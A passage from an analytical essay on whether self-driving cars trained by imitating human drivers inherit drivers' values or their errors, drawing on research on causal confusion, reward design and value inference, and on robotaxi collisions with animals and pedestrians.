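Suppose the 2.7% of drivers who aim for the turtle move 90 centimetres towards it and everyone else holds the same line. The average shift is then 0.027 × 90, or 2.4 centimetres. Engineers get this kind of average if they train a network to minimise squared errors or to fit a single bell curve to the steering. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the single bell curve as the standard choice for continuous actions. Even if the car samples from the fitted curve, it will move as far as 90 centimetres only about once in a billion passes, because a bell curve can't represent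 a few people doing something quite different from everyone else.

Averaging drivers' actions can create harm that no driver intended. If a turtle were in the middle of the lane, and half the drivers steered left round it and half steered right, the average would go straight over it. *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports a milder effect, in which a network trained to minimise average squared error reproduced a driver's main pattern but smoothed away the quick variations.

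If an analyst treats all these people as one driver and fits a logit model, the log odds of stopping for the turtle rather than aiming at it are ln(3.3/2.7), or 0.2. The log odds of driving past over either alternative are more than 3. The model therefore describes someone who slightly prefers saving turtles to crushing them but would much rather drive past, which fits neither the rescuers nor the people who aim.

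### Braking because the car is already braking

Cars trained by imitation can also acquire habits that their demonstrators never had. Suppose a car records ten frames a second for ten minutes, and the driver brakes 20 times. The rule "do whatever you did in the last frame" is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which happens in 40 of the 6,000 frames. The rule therefore predicts the driver's braking correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, but a car that follows it will never start to brake.

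De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call this kind of error causal confusion in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, a network whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when a light there is on, because the light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A second network, with the dashboard covered, has to rely on the view of the road and drives better despite having less information. Performance also got worse in several games and simulated control tasks when they added the demonstrator's previous action to the network's input.

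The same thing can happen without a light, because a network that sees the last few seconds of video can detect whether the car was braking. Wen, Lin and colleagues call the result a copycat in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). Codevilla, Santana and colleagues describe a related fault in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which a car trained by imitation stops and doesn't start again. In the recordings, a stationary car usually stays stationary for a while, so the network learns to associate low speed with not accelerating.

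A driver's concern for a dog shows mainly in the frames where the driver starts to brake, and those are the frames a copycat gets wrong. The resulting car would look callous, but neither the drivers' values nor their mistakes would be the cause. Ordinary tests can miss the problem because a copycat predicts recorded driving very well.

Researchers then tried several remedies. Some hid the car's past movements from the network during part of its training. Wen and colleagues trained their network to discard information about the previous action, and later gave more weight to the frames in which the driver's action changes. None of these remedies has ended the problem, and *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) still lists causal confusion among the persistent difficulties of imitation. It also warns that simulated traffic trained by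 imitation may match the recordings yet respond implausibly when something changes.

### Automatic behaviour

In the driving simulators, people's choices revealed less about their values when they had one second to decide than when they had four. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), which compared two Facebook algorithms, suggests that systems trained on quick behaviour also learn more prejudice. The News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns from how people scroll and click, which they do with little thought. "People You May Know" suggests new friends and learns from whom people add, which they usually think about a bit longer.

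The researchers audited the News Feed and the friend recommender in the United States and India. The News Feed ranked posts by friends from a user's own racial or religious group above posts by other friends, but the researchers detected no such bias in the friend recommender. This is surprising if the algorithms only learned whom people like, since someone who would rather not see Black friends' posts would presumably also be less keen to add Black friends.

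The audit alone can't show that automatic behaviour caused the bias, because the two algorithms differ in other ways. Choosing posts is different from choosing friends, and Facebook designed the systems separately. But the researchers also ran a laboratory experiment, in which more automatic choices again led to more biased algorithms. Together, these results make their explanation fairly convincing.

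Deciding whether to stop for a pedestrian is more like scrolling than choosing a friend. If the racial gap in the Portland crossing experiments comes from quick reactions that drivers would disown, a car trained on those drivers could still copy it. Nobody has shown this for cars, and a network that always took the most common action might widen the gap or remove it. At the painted crossing, the stopping rates were 59 per cent for White pedestrians and 49 per cent for Black pedestrians. A network that learned these rates and always took the more common action would stop for every White pedestrian and no Black pedestrians. If both rates had been above 50 per cent, it would have stopped for everyone.

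### Adding a reward to the copy

Because cloned cars crash in situations that the recordings rarely cover, developers often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this at Waymo, with more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their training objective has two parts:

total = reward + λ × log-probability of the human's action

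The second part is the negative of the cloning loss, and λ sets the weight given to imitation. The reward only penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, or for leaving the road. Lu and colleagues relied on imitation for every other aspect of good driving.

They tested several systems in simulation on the 1 per cent of scenes most likely to cause a collision. They counted any collision or departure from the road as a failure, and measured progress as the distance covered across all scenes relative to the distance the human driver covered.

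| Training | Failures in the hardest scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 88% |

In adversarial imitation, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from recorded driving, and the policy learns to produce driving that the network misclassifies as recorded. Cloning combined with the reward led to 38 per cent fewer failures than this method, but the car covered less ground. In an ordinary mix of scenes, the combined system was no safer than adversarial imitation, so its advantage came from the hard scenes.

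The reward also changed the kinds of mistakes the car made. Lu and colleagues classified a sample of 40 failures from each system. With adversarial imitation, the car clipped another object 16 times and left the road eight times. With the reward, which measured clearance but took no account of lanes, these fell to eight and two, but collisions after the car strayed into another lane rose from none to seven.

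When they added a small reward for progress, the car covered much more ground with little loss of safety, but a large reward made it less safe. Someone therefore had to decide how much risk to accept for less delay. Imitation had seemed to avoid this decision, which Elluswamy argued should come from human data.

An animal has no place in this reward, so the car would have to learn about animals from the drivers. But the reward could still change how it treats them. Suppose drivers often swerve round hedgehogs and pass within half a metre of the kerb. The car loses points for doing the same and none for hitting a hedgehog, so training will push it towards driving on. Nobody would have chosen to count hedgehogs for less. (This was a research system, and says little about how Waymo's cars in service treat animals.)

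Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety*, measured the conflict between copying people and avoiding collisions at a German roundabout. Their policies controlled only the car's speed along a fixed path. The researchers compared 15-second drives with a human's drive in the same scene.

| Training | Average distance from the human's position | Drives with a collision |
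|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 13.2 m | 86% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.7 m | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 8.1 m | 17% |
| Both, with replayed traffic | 4.6 m | 28% |
| Both, with replayed and reactive traffic | 4.7 m | 10% |

Adversarial imitation stays closer to the human than reinforcement learning alone, but it crashes more. The method in the last row does about as well as the best of the others on closeness and better than all of them on safety, so much of the apparent conflict between the two came from the training methods. Driving datasets rarely contain dangerous driving, as Koeberle and colleagues point out, so the conflict can't have come mainly from reckless demonstrators, and the clone that crashed in 86 per cent of drives was making its own mistakes.

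Some of these crashes weren't the policy's fault either, because replayed cars follow their recorded paths and will run into anything in the way. Yet with cars that could react, the best combined policy crashed in 32 per cent of drives instead of 10, because it had partly learned to avoid the particular traffic in the recordings.

Their reward also shows why nobody should read an engineer's numbers as moral weights. The car lost 2 points for a collision and earned up to 0.1 points per step for speed. If each step lasted a tenth of a second and the penalty applied once, a crash cancelled out the reward for two seconds at full speed. The researchers surely don't think a crash is only as bad as losing two seconds of fast driving. They needed numbers that made the training work, and a policy can learn to avoid crashes from a fairly small penalty if it gives up little reward by avoiding them.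 But those numbers do affect what the car does when it has to choose between speed and safety.

Zhang, Tu and colleagues report in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* that simulated drivers trained only by imitation often collide or leave the road, because their training includes no explicit driving rules.

More recent systems apply the same approach to networks that drive directly from camera images. In *RAD* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues first trained such a network on human driving and then let it practise in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. It collided about a third as often as comparable networks trained only by imitation. Two parts of its reward penalised collisions with moving and stationary objects. The other two penalised straying from the human driver's path and heading, so the drivers' habits could also influence the car during practice.

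*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a driving model that also writes out its reasons. After reinforcement learning, another model rated those reasons 45 per cent higher, and they matched the car's actions 37 per cent better. That could help engineers find out why a car ignored a dog. But the training rewards reasons that a critic rates as convincing for the car's action, and these may differ from the reasons of the human driver whose action the car first learned from.

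### Aims inferred from routes and merges

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer what people want from what they do. Rawat and Rust describe one example, a route-choice system for Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues measured success mainly by how often the recommended route matched the one a traveller had taken, so the improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is in predicting behaviour. That is good evidence that the system is useful, but the measure also counts a recommendation as a success when it matches a road the traveller always takes out of habit.

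In one of the paper's examples, a map error distorts the inferred reward. The map wrongly listed a road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers kept using the road, and the system fitted this behaviour by giving that stretch a large positive reward. The reward implies that drivers especially like that stretch, when in fact they knew the gate was open. The error is harmless, even helpful, for recommending routes, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know how much drivers mind trespassing.

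A study of merging cars tried to infer something closer to a moral weight. In 2019, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how someone trades their own reward against another person's. Their model gives each driver an angle φ and assumes that the driver maximises

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

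Each driver's angle describes how they weigh their own reward against another person's. At 0 degrees the driver ignores the other person, at 45 both count equally, and at 90 only the other person counts. At −45 degrees the driver is competitive and values the other person's loss as much as an equal gain of their own. The researchers first used recordings of a Los Angeles highway to learn the rewards for things such as progress and comfort. They then estimated each driver's angle from how the car moved.

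The baseline was a model in which drivers treated other cars as moving obstacles. Across 92 merges, the squared error in position was 5 per cent lower than the baseline when everyone in the model anticipated the others but cared only about themselves, 18 per cent lower when each driver had the single angle that fitted best, and 25 per cent lower when the angle could change during the merge.

The changing angle is the best predictor but the hardest to interpret as a value, because an estimate that can change from moment to moment will also reflect any errors in the rest of the model. In the researchers' main example, a driver in the through lane at first leaves no gap and looks egoistic. Three seconds later the driver drops back and looks more prosocial, then closes up and looks egoistic again once the other car has merged. People don't change how much they care about a stranger twice in a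 few seconds. The driver may have noticed the other car late, or seen that it was coming in anyway and braked to avoid a crash.

Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others. Everyone who drives on a highway has to merge onto it, so these aren't two kinds of people. A driver whose lane is about to end has to push in, and that pressure can look like a wish to beat the other car. The estimates help a self-driving car predict whether the next driver will let it in. But a car that adopted them as its own values would become more competitive at every slip road because of how the road is built.

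### Copying what people say

Language models learn mainly from text, so their answers to trolley problems draw on what people have written about such choices, as well as on later training by their developers. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like human players, the models generally favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in several other ways.

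The models' preferences also tended to be stronger than people's. This could happen if a model gave its most likely answer each time, because it would then always save the humans even if people save them in only 75 per cent of cases. Developers' later training could have the same effect. The experiment measured the models' answers and did not test whether a car using one of them would detect the pet.

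Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a driving policy on human ratings. In each of 200 imaginary emergencies, the car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers asked two students which of two outcomes was more ethical, trained a model to predict their answers, and used its output for most of the policy's reward. The policy chose the action with the fewest casualties in 42.5 per cent of test cases. When the researchers replaced the students' ratings with a fixed reward, the figure was 90.3 per cent.

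Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the students had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving lives and that the policy faithfully learned this, but it seems at least as likely that the training failed. Swerving left was the right answer in half of the scenarios, yet the policy trained on ratings never did it, although it did swerve right. Someone who dislikes intervening should avoid both, and hardly anyone has a moral objection to turning left. The researchers also report that their model of the students' preferences overfitted to noise, and they accept that two raters can't represent people in general.

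## Animals, pedestrians and the self-driving cars now on the road

Researchers who train a policy in a laboratory know which recordings it learned from and which rewards they added. Outsiders know far less about how the self-driving taxis on American streets were trained, so a collision with an animal is by itself weak evidence about whose values the car has copied.

### What shapes the cars

Tesla, whose cars navigate with cameras, has said the most about imitation. Elluswamy claims that its cars learn human values, but he also says that the company uses reinforcement learning as well as imitation and chooses which recordings to train on.

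Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, also uses radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Its researchers published the mixture of imitation and reward described earlier, but that paper doesn't describe the software in the taxis. Other influences on how the taxis drive are easier to identify. Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that the cars drive "based on the rules of the road that we give them" and keep to speed limits that many people ignore. In eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, Waymo's Chris Ludwick confirms that the company is also making its cars more assertive because San Francisco gets so busy. In doing so, the company decided how to weigh time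 against other people's convenience, and perhaps some of their safety.

Avride is a smaller company that tests its cars in Austin, Texas. When one of them killed a duck there, Avride's public reply covered stop signs and routes, so an outsider can't tell from it how much of its driving the car learned from people.

### KitKat

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo ran over KitKat, a tabby cat, outside the shop where he lived in San Francisco's Mission District. Three days later, the company said that he had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Witnesses told Mission Local (2025) that he had first sat in front of the car for about seven seconds.

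Security footage released by the shop's owner in December shows the cat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds, according to Mission Local. A passer-by, Meg Brigman, crouched beside the tyre and tried to coax him out. She stepped back, the car drove off, and a rear tyre hit him. A Waymo spokeswoman's account of the car's own video, in The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), matches this footage. She says the company left Brigman out of its statement to avoid suggesting that Brigman was to blame. The cat did move towards the back of the car at the end, so "darted" may be fair for the last second or so, but it describes the preceding half minute poorly.

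Limited perception is part of the explanation. Waymo confirmed that its cars have no sensors underneath, and a human driver can't see under a car either. But the cat was in front of the car before he went under it, and the car still drove off. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that the cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. She added that they have no memory. That fits how this car behaved, but it is too strong as a general claim, because tracking software can keep an object on its list after it disappears from view.

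The software also apparently treated Brigman only as an obstacle, since the spokeswoman said the car pulled away once she had moved out of its path. Her behaviour was the best available evidence that something was under the car. Brigman thinks a human driver would have stopped to ask her what was wrong. Imitation may not teach this easily, because drivers nearly always pull away when a pedestrian steps clear, and they are usually right to. Very few recordings will show a pedestrian who has just been peering under the bumper.

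None of this suggests that the car gave cats a low weight. If the software no longer represented the cat, the weight it gave cats could not have affected what the car did. The car's logs could settle the matter by showing whether it detected the cat in those first seconds, how long it tracked the cat, and what probability it assigned to something being under the wheels. Engineers could then rerun the scene with a crawling toddler, keeping the detection confidence and the time out of view the same. If the car still pulled away, the fault would lie in its memory and not in a low weight for cats.

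A month later, in Scottsdale, Arizona, a Waymo stopped on the foot of a teenager who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency crews lifted the car, KQED reports. Waymo says the passenger had opened the door at 35 mph and tried to leave before the car stopped. The car should have moved off the foot, whereas the one in San Francisco should have stayed where it was. A failure to identify what was under the wheels could explain both errors. The Scottsdale error could also be explained by a rule that the car must not move after touching someone.

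### Two dogs and a duck

On 30 November 2025, at about eight in the evening, another Waymo hit a small, unleashed dog in San Francisco. Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis 'pet destroyers'* (2026), a repost of a Daily Mail article, reports that the dog had severe pelvic injuries and that its family had it put down. Slashdot's *Waymo Hits a Dog In San Francisco, Reigniting Safety Debate* (2025) quotes a passenger who wasn't sure that a human driver would have avoided the dog. Waymo's statement didn't include speed, distance or braking time. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the car detected the dog too late, wrongly predicted where it would run, or was in a collision that no car could have avoided.

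There is better public information about a Tesla collision. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the company's reports to the regulator. In September 2025, a Tesla with a safety monitor aboard was going through a green light at 27 mph when a dog ran into the junction. The car slowed and steered left, but the dog hit the bottom of the front bumper and then ran away. The car detected the dog and tried to avoid it, so its policy gave some weight to the dog, or at least to the impact. At 27 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard needs about 16 metres to stop. If the dog appeared any closer than that, braking alone could not have prevented contact, whatever weight the policy gave the dog.

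The Avride case looks worse. In spring 2026 one of the company's cars ran over a mother duck near her nest by a lake in Austin. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a resident, Lewis Pierce, who wrote that the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all" and had also gone through a stop sign. Avride replied that the car's data showed complete stops at every relevant sign. It said it was investigating and would keep its cars off the roads around the lake for now. In the reply as Landymore quotes it, Avride doesn't address whether the car detected the duck.

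Suppose Pierce is right that the car never slowed. It is tempting to conclude that the software put no value on ducks, but a simple model shows why that doesn't follow. Let p be the probability, by the software's estimate, that the thing ahead is an animal that will stay in the way, w the cost it attaches to hitting one, and c the cost of braking. The car brakes only if p × w is greater than c. With c at 3, both of these cars drive on:

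| | p | w | p × w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure it is a duck, cares little | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Cares a lot, thinks it is probably a leaf or will fly off | 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 |

Witnesses can't see p, but the car's logs may contain something like it. Engineers might also have set the software to ignore small objects, since a car that brakes for every plastic bag is likely to be hit from behind. A written specification would reveal that design choice.

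A person was also in the driver's seat of the Avride car and, by Pierce's account, didn't stop either. They may not have seen the duck, may have trusted the car to brake, or may have had instructions not to intervene for small animals. If this drive had been used as training data, it would have been another human demonstration of running over a duck.

### Why the counts mislead

By December 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had recorded at least 14 collisions between Waymos and animals since 2021. Five of the animals died, according to No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog*. According to more recent figures in Ghanamma, which partly overlap with these, Waymo reported at least nine collisions with animals from July 2025 to July 2026, six of them with domestic animals, and Tesla reported one.

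The true totals are probably higher, because the reporting rules were not written with animals in mind. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as an impact with another road user or with property that causes damage, injury or death. Its "vulnerable road users" are all people. The order doesn't mention pets or wildlife, so some of these answers are inferences from its wording:

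| Collision | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|
| A driverless taxi injures a pedestrian | Yes, within five days |
| A driverless taxi kills someone's dog | Probably, if the dog counts as property |
| A driverless taxi kills a wild duck and has no damage | Apparently not |
| A customer's car kills a dog while driver-assistance software is steering | No, unless an airbag opens or someone is killed or taken to hospital |

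The last row matters most for Tesla. Its customers' cars, which run driver-assistance software that a person must supervise, vastly outnumber its robotaxis. Hardly any of the animals the customers' cars hit will appear in the federal data.

Comparing companies is also hard. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that its counts aren't adjusted for fleet size or miles driven. Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's Austin service had covered roughly 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. The service had reported one crash involving an animal, the dog at the green light. One event in that distance is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one per 140,000 miles and one per 32 million, so it can't show whether Teslas hit animals more or less often than Waymos do.

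There is also no good baseline for how often human drivers kill animals. San Francisco doesn't count these deaths. In The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025), a spokeswoman for the city's animal-control agency put the number in the hundreds each year and said the agency's cooler then held 12 cats thought to be recent victims. Most people who hit a cat don't report it, whereas a robotaxi records the collision on video. Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers cover crashes that injure people or set off airbags, and collisions with cats seldom do either. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) cites an insurance-industry study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Some of that advantage probably carries over to animals, but all of it may not, because a cat is much smaller than a car and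 doesn't follow traffic rules.

Some of Waymo's individual reports give a little more detail. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-3010*, a cat stepped off the kerb in Phoenix at 11.30 one night in April 2022, and a car travelling at 24 mph hit it. The report mentions braking only after the contact. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-8120*, from June 2024, a cat ran in front of a car travelling at 35 mph and hit the car's rear left side, so the cat may have turned back. The first car may have detected the cat late, and the second cat's movement may have been hard to predict, but the company's accounts are too brief to establish either.

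### Grey kittens

On 3 October 2026 Tesla extended the closing time of its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, explained on X why the cars still stopped so early: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, notes that the service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025, and that cameras are worst at finding a dark animal on a dark road, while lidar, which Musk has long dismissed as a crutch, supplies its own light.

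Later that month, Musk called Waymos "pet destroyers" in an interview and said that Tesla had solved the kitten problem and would send out an update. According to Ghanamma, he gave no data and no date for the update.

If Musk's explanation is right, Tesla's cars have trouble seeing dark cats at night, and the company has been giving up late-evening fares partly to protect them. Managers made that trade when they set the closing time. The cars didn't learn it from Tesla's drivers, since people drive at night even though they miss many dark cats. The managers may have been thinking of the headlines about KitKat as much as the animals' safety. Tesla may also find it more comfortable to talk about pets than about people in dark clothing, who are similarly hard for a camera to see.

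Better detection might not be enough, because a clone that detects every cat can still copy drivers who failed to see them, as in the night-cat calculation. Tesla would also have to correct those drivers' examples or add a penalty for hitting animals. One test would be to put dummy cats of different shades on a closed road at night. If the updated cars avoided pale cats but hit grey ones, the remaining fault would be in their vision. If they hit both equally often, the cause would have to lie elsewhere.

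### Rolling stops

Rolling slowly through a stop sign is a habit, and Tesla's cars have had it in two quite different ways.

The first was a rule that Tesla's engineers wrote, not a habit that a network learned from careless drivers. In October 2020 Tesla gave its Full Self-Driving Beta, the driver-assistance software it was testing with customers, an option to pass a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. People at Tesla knew that drivers do this and decided to allow it. The car could do so only if all roads into the junction had stop signs and limits of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and it had detected no pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby. After talks with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and switched the option off with a software update.

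The second way came with a later version that learned to drive from video. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk says that 95 per cent of people creep through stop signs. During a livestreamed drive that August, Musk said that hardly anyone stops completely, and that Tesla had to find recordings of the few who do because the regulator wanted full stops.

If 5 per cent of the recorded drivers stop fully, as in Isaacson's figure, a clone that samples from the records will stop at one sign in 20, and one that always takes the most common action will never stop. To make full stops half of the training examples, engineers have to count each one 19 times, and to make them 90 per cent, 171 times. With the higher weighting, the car's behaviour at stop signs depends more on whoever chose the weighting than on the drivers.

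The habit of rolling through an empty junction isn't obviously a mistake. Many drivers would defend it, and the 2020 rule was close to the version they would defend, since it applied only when the software detected nobody. They wouldn't defend rolling through out of routine, without looking properly for a cyclist. The two look the same on video unless a cyclist is there. The law requires a full stop in both cases, so a company has to choose whether its cars do what drivers do, what drivers would defend or what the law requires.

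Waymo's trouble with school buses might have a similar cause, but the evidence is weaker. School officials in Austin documented 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing school buses in the autumn of 2025. The cars could have learned this from human drivers, who also do it, or they could have misread the buses' signals. Riggs looked into the cases and told KQED that they varied and that the Waymos weren't entirely at fault in all of them.

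### The attentive driver

On 23 January 2026, during the morning drop-off at a school in Santa Monica, California, a child stepped into the road from behind an SUV. A Waymo self-driving car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and hit the child, who suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

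Waymo has used this model since 2022. It represents a driver who is sober and watching the road, and who brakes after a delay that depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear. This amounts to a human demonstrator without lapses, a much more demanding standard than the average driver.

Waymo's claim implies that its car began to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner than a good driver would have, assuming that both the car and the model driver start at 17 mph and brake at 7 metres per second squared. Slowing to 14 mph then takes 1.3 metres and slowing to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres, and a car at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. That head start is plausible for a computer with lidar, but a modest error in the model's reaction time would remove most of the advantage.

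Waymo's comparison is also a claim about skill, not about how much the car values a child. A driver trades a child's safety against a few seconds' delay earlier, when choosing how fast to pass parked cars outside a school. On the same assumptions, a driver with the model's reactions who had approached at 12 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. The comparison starts the model driver at 17 mph, so it leaves out the choice of speed, which is the best evidence of moral weights. Riggs fairly points out, in Waymo's favour, that many people drive past schools faster than its cars do.

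NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board were both investigating the crash by the end of January. To judge Waymo's claim, they would need to know when the child first became visible, when the brakes came on, and why the car was going 17 mph. They could then run the model again from lower speeds.

### Whether designers should count animals

The philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Yip Fai Tse argue in *AI ethics: the case for including animals* (2022) that animals' suffering matters in its own right and that people who build AI systems have neglected it. Self-driving cars could greatly reduce the number of animals killed on roads, but Singer and Tse warn, in a passage that the No Kill Advocacy Center quotes, that this depends on designers choosing to build the cars that way. They say that existing systems protect only animals big enough to damage the car, such as moose. Tesla's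 work on kittens suggests that this is no longer true of every company.

Singer and Tse want designers to choose a better moral weight for animals, whatever drivers' behaviour implies. This directly challenges imitation, because if drivers give animals too little weight, a car that copies them perfectly will too, and removing the drivers' lapses won't correct that.

One reply is that people come first. A German government ethics commission wrote in 2017 that self-driving cars must accept harm to animals if that prevents injury to people. A reader of Mission Local wrote that how the cars treat cats and dogs doesn't matter as long as the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

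The commission's rule is easy to accept, but it settles only cases in which somebody might get hurt. Suppose that braking hard for a hedgehog saves its life and adds a one-in-a-million chance that the car behind will kill someone. Braking is right only if a hedgehog counts for more than a millionth of a person, and reasonable people could disagree about that. When the rear camera shows an empty road, the added risk is close to zero, and braking is right if the hedgehog's life matters more than a jolt and a few seconds' delay. On the Mission Local reader's view, the car could drive on even then. Few of the drivers who answered surveys about wildlife would agree, regardless of how they themselves drive.

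## Methods that separate values from errors

A company that wanted its cars to give animals the weight its customers would defend couldn't learn that weight from driving records alone. Any values fit any behaviour unless the analyst assumes something about how people turn aims into actions. Economists, transport planners and computer scientists have supplemented behavioural records with data on what happened afterwards, survey answers, models of people's errors, or demonstrations that contain fewer errors.

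### Missed cases and false alarms

Radiologists who see similar patients disagree about how many have pneumonia. One who diagnoses it often may be especially worried about missing a case, or may be bad at reading X-rays. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated these explanations using 4.7 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals. They split each decision into two steps. The radiologist first judges how likely the patient is to have pneumonia, which takes skill, and then diagnoses it if that likelihood is above a cutoff. The cutoff depends on how bad the radiologist thinks a missed case is compared with unnecessary antibiotics.

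The table applies this idea to three invented radiologists, who each see 1,000 patients, 50 of them with pneumonia. Each radiologist gets a noisy impression of how ill a patient is. The average impressions of sick and healthy patients differ by three standard deviations of the noise for a skilled radiologist and by two for a less skilled one. Each radiologist sets the cutoff that does the least harm by their own values.

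| Radiologist | Sick, diagnosed | Sick, missed | Healthy, diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled; a miss is 7 times as bad as a false alarm | 44 | 6 | 32 |
| Less skilled; a miss is 7 times as bad | 35 | 15 | 64 |
| Skilled; a miss is no worse than a false alarm | 35 | 15 | 6 |

The less skilled radiologist and the unworried one miss the same number of patients but differ in their false alarms, so counting only misses would not distinguish them.

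Hospitals can't count false alarms directly, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. But a researcher can count diagnoses and missed cases, meaning patients who went home undiagnosed and returned with pneumonia within ten days. X-rays usually go to whoever is on call, so radiologists at the same hospital see much the same mix of patients. If 50 in every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, a radiologist who diagnoses it in 99 of 1,000 and misses 15 cases must have been right 35 times and raised 64 false alarms.

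In the veterans' hospitals, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. This would not happen if they were equally skilled and differed only in their cutoffs, so their skill must differ. With a fuller model, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated that the average radiologist treats a missed case as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. This ratio ranged from 5.6 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 7.9 at the 90th. Differences in skill explained 39 per cent of the variation in their decisions and 78 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Less skilled radiologists diagnosed more because they were less sure and considered a miss worse than an unnecessary diagnosis, so a rule that made everyone diagnose at the same rate could leave patients worse off.

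The same table could describe three drivers, with braking in place of diagnosis. Each driver passes 1,000 people at the kerb, 50 of whom are about to step out. The driver with poor eyesight brakes 99 times and the unworried driver brakes 41 times, but each fails to brake for 15 of the people who step out. If engineers knew which failures came from poor eyesight, better cameras could correct what a clone learns from the driver with poor eyesight, but not what it learns from the unworried driver.

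Driving records are incomplete in the same way as the hospital's. If the driver keeps going, the camera shows whether the pedestrian stepped out. If the driver brakes, nobody learns what the pedestrian would have done otherwise, and the braking may have encouraged them to cross. Random assignment is the hardest condition to meet, because people choose their own roads and hours. A taxi firm whose software assigns trips without regard to who is driving would come closest to meeting it. Collisions are also rare, so an analyst would probably have to count very late braking as a miss.

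The figure of 6.7 depends on radiologists choosing their cutoffs well, though the finding that skill differs does not. Suppose the less skilled person in the table wrongly believes they are skilled, and so waits for a stronger signal before acting. An analyst who assumes people know their own skill will mistake this overconfidence for indifference, concluding that the person considers a miss only 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm when the true figure is 7. This is a serious worry for drivers because they get so little feedback.

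### Choices that no preference explains

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) studies how judges in New York City decide which defendants to release before trial. A judge is supposed to predict who will fail to return to court. Rambachan tests whether any set of preferences, combined with accurate beliefs about that risk, could explain a judge's choices. The test allows judges to differ in their preferences and to have noticed things in the courtroom that aren't in the records.

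If a judge may care directly about every detail of a defendant, some preference could explain any pattern of decisions, and the test could not identify errors. Rambachan therefore assumes that certain details, such as whether the defendant has missed court before, matter to the judge only as evidence of risk. The test also needs a limit on how risky the detained defendants could have been, since nobody saw what they would have done if released. Because defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random, the outcomes of defendants released by more lenient judges provide that limit.

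The test then checks whether a judge ranked defendants wrongly by risk. Among defendants whom the judge has no other reason to treat differently, the risk of those released should not exceed the highest risk that those detained could have had. At least 20 per cent of the judges failed this test between 2008 and 2013. Their beliefs responded too little to the difference between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants.

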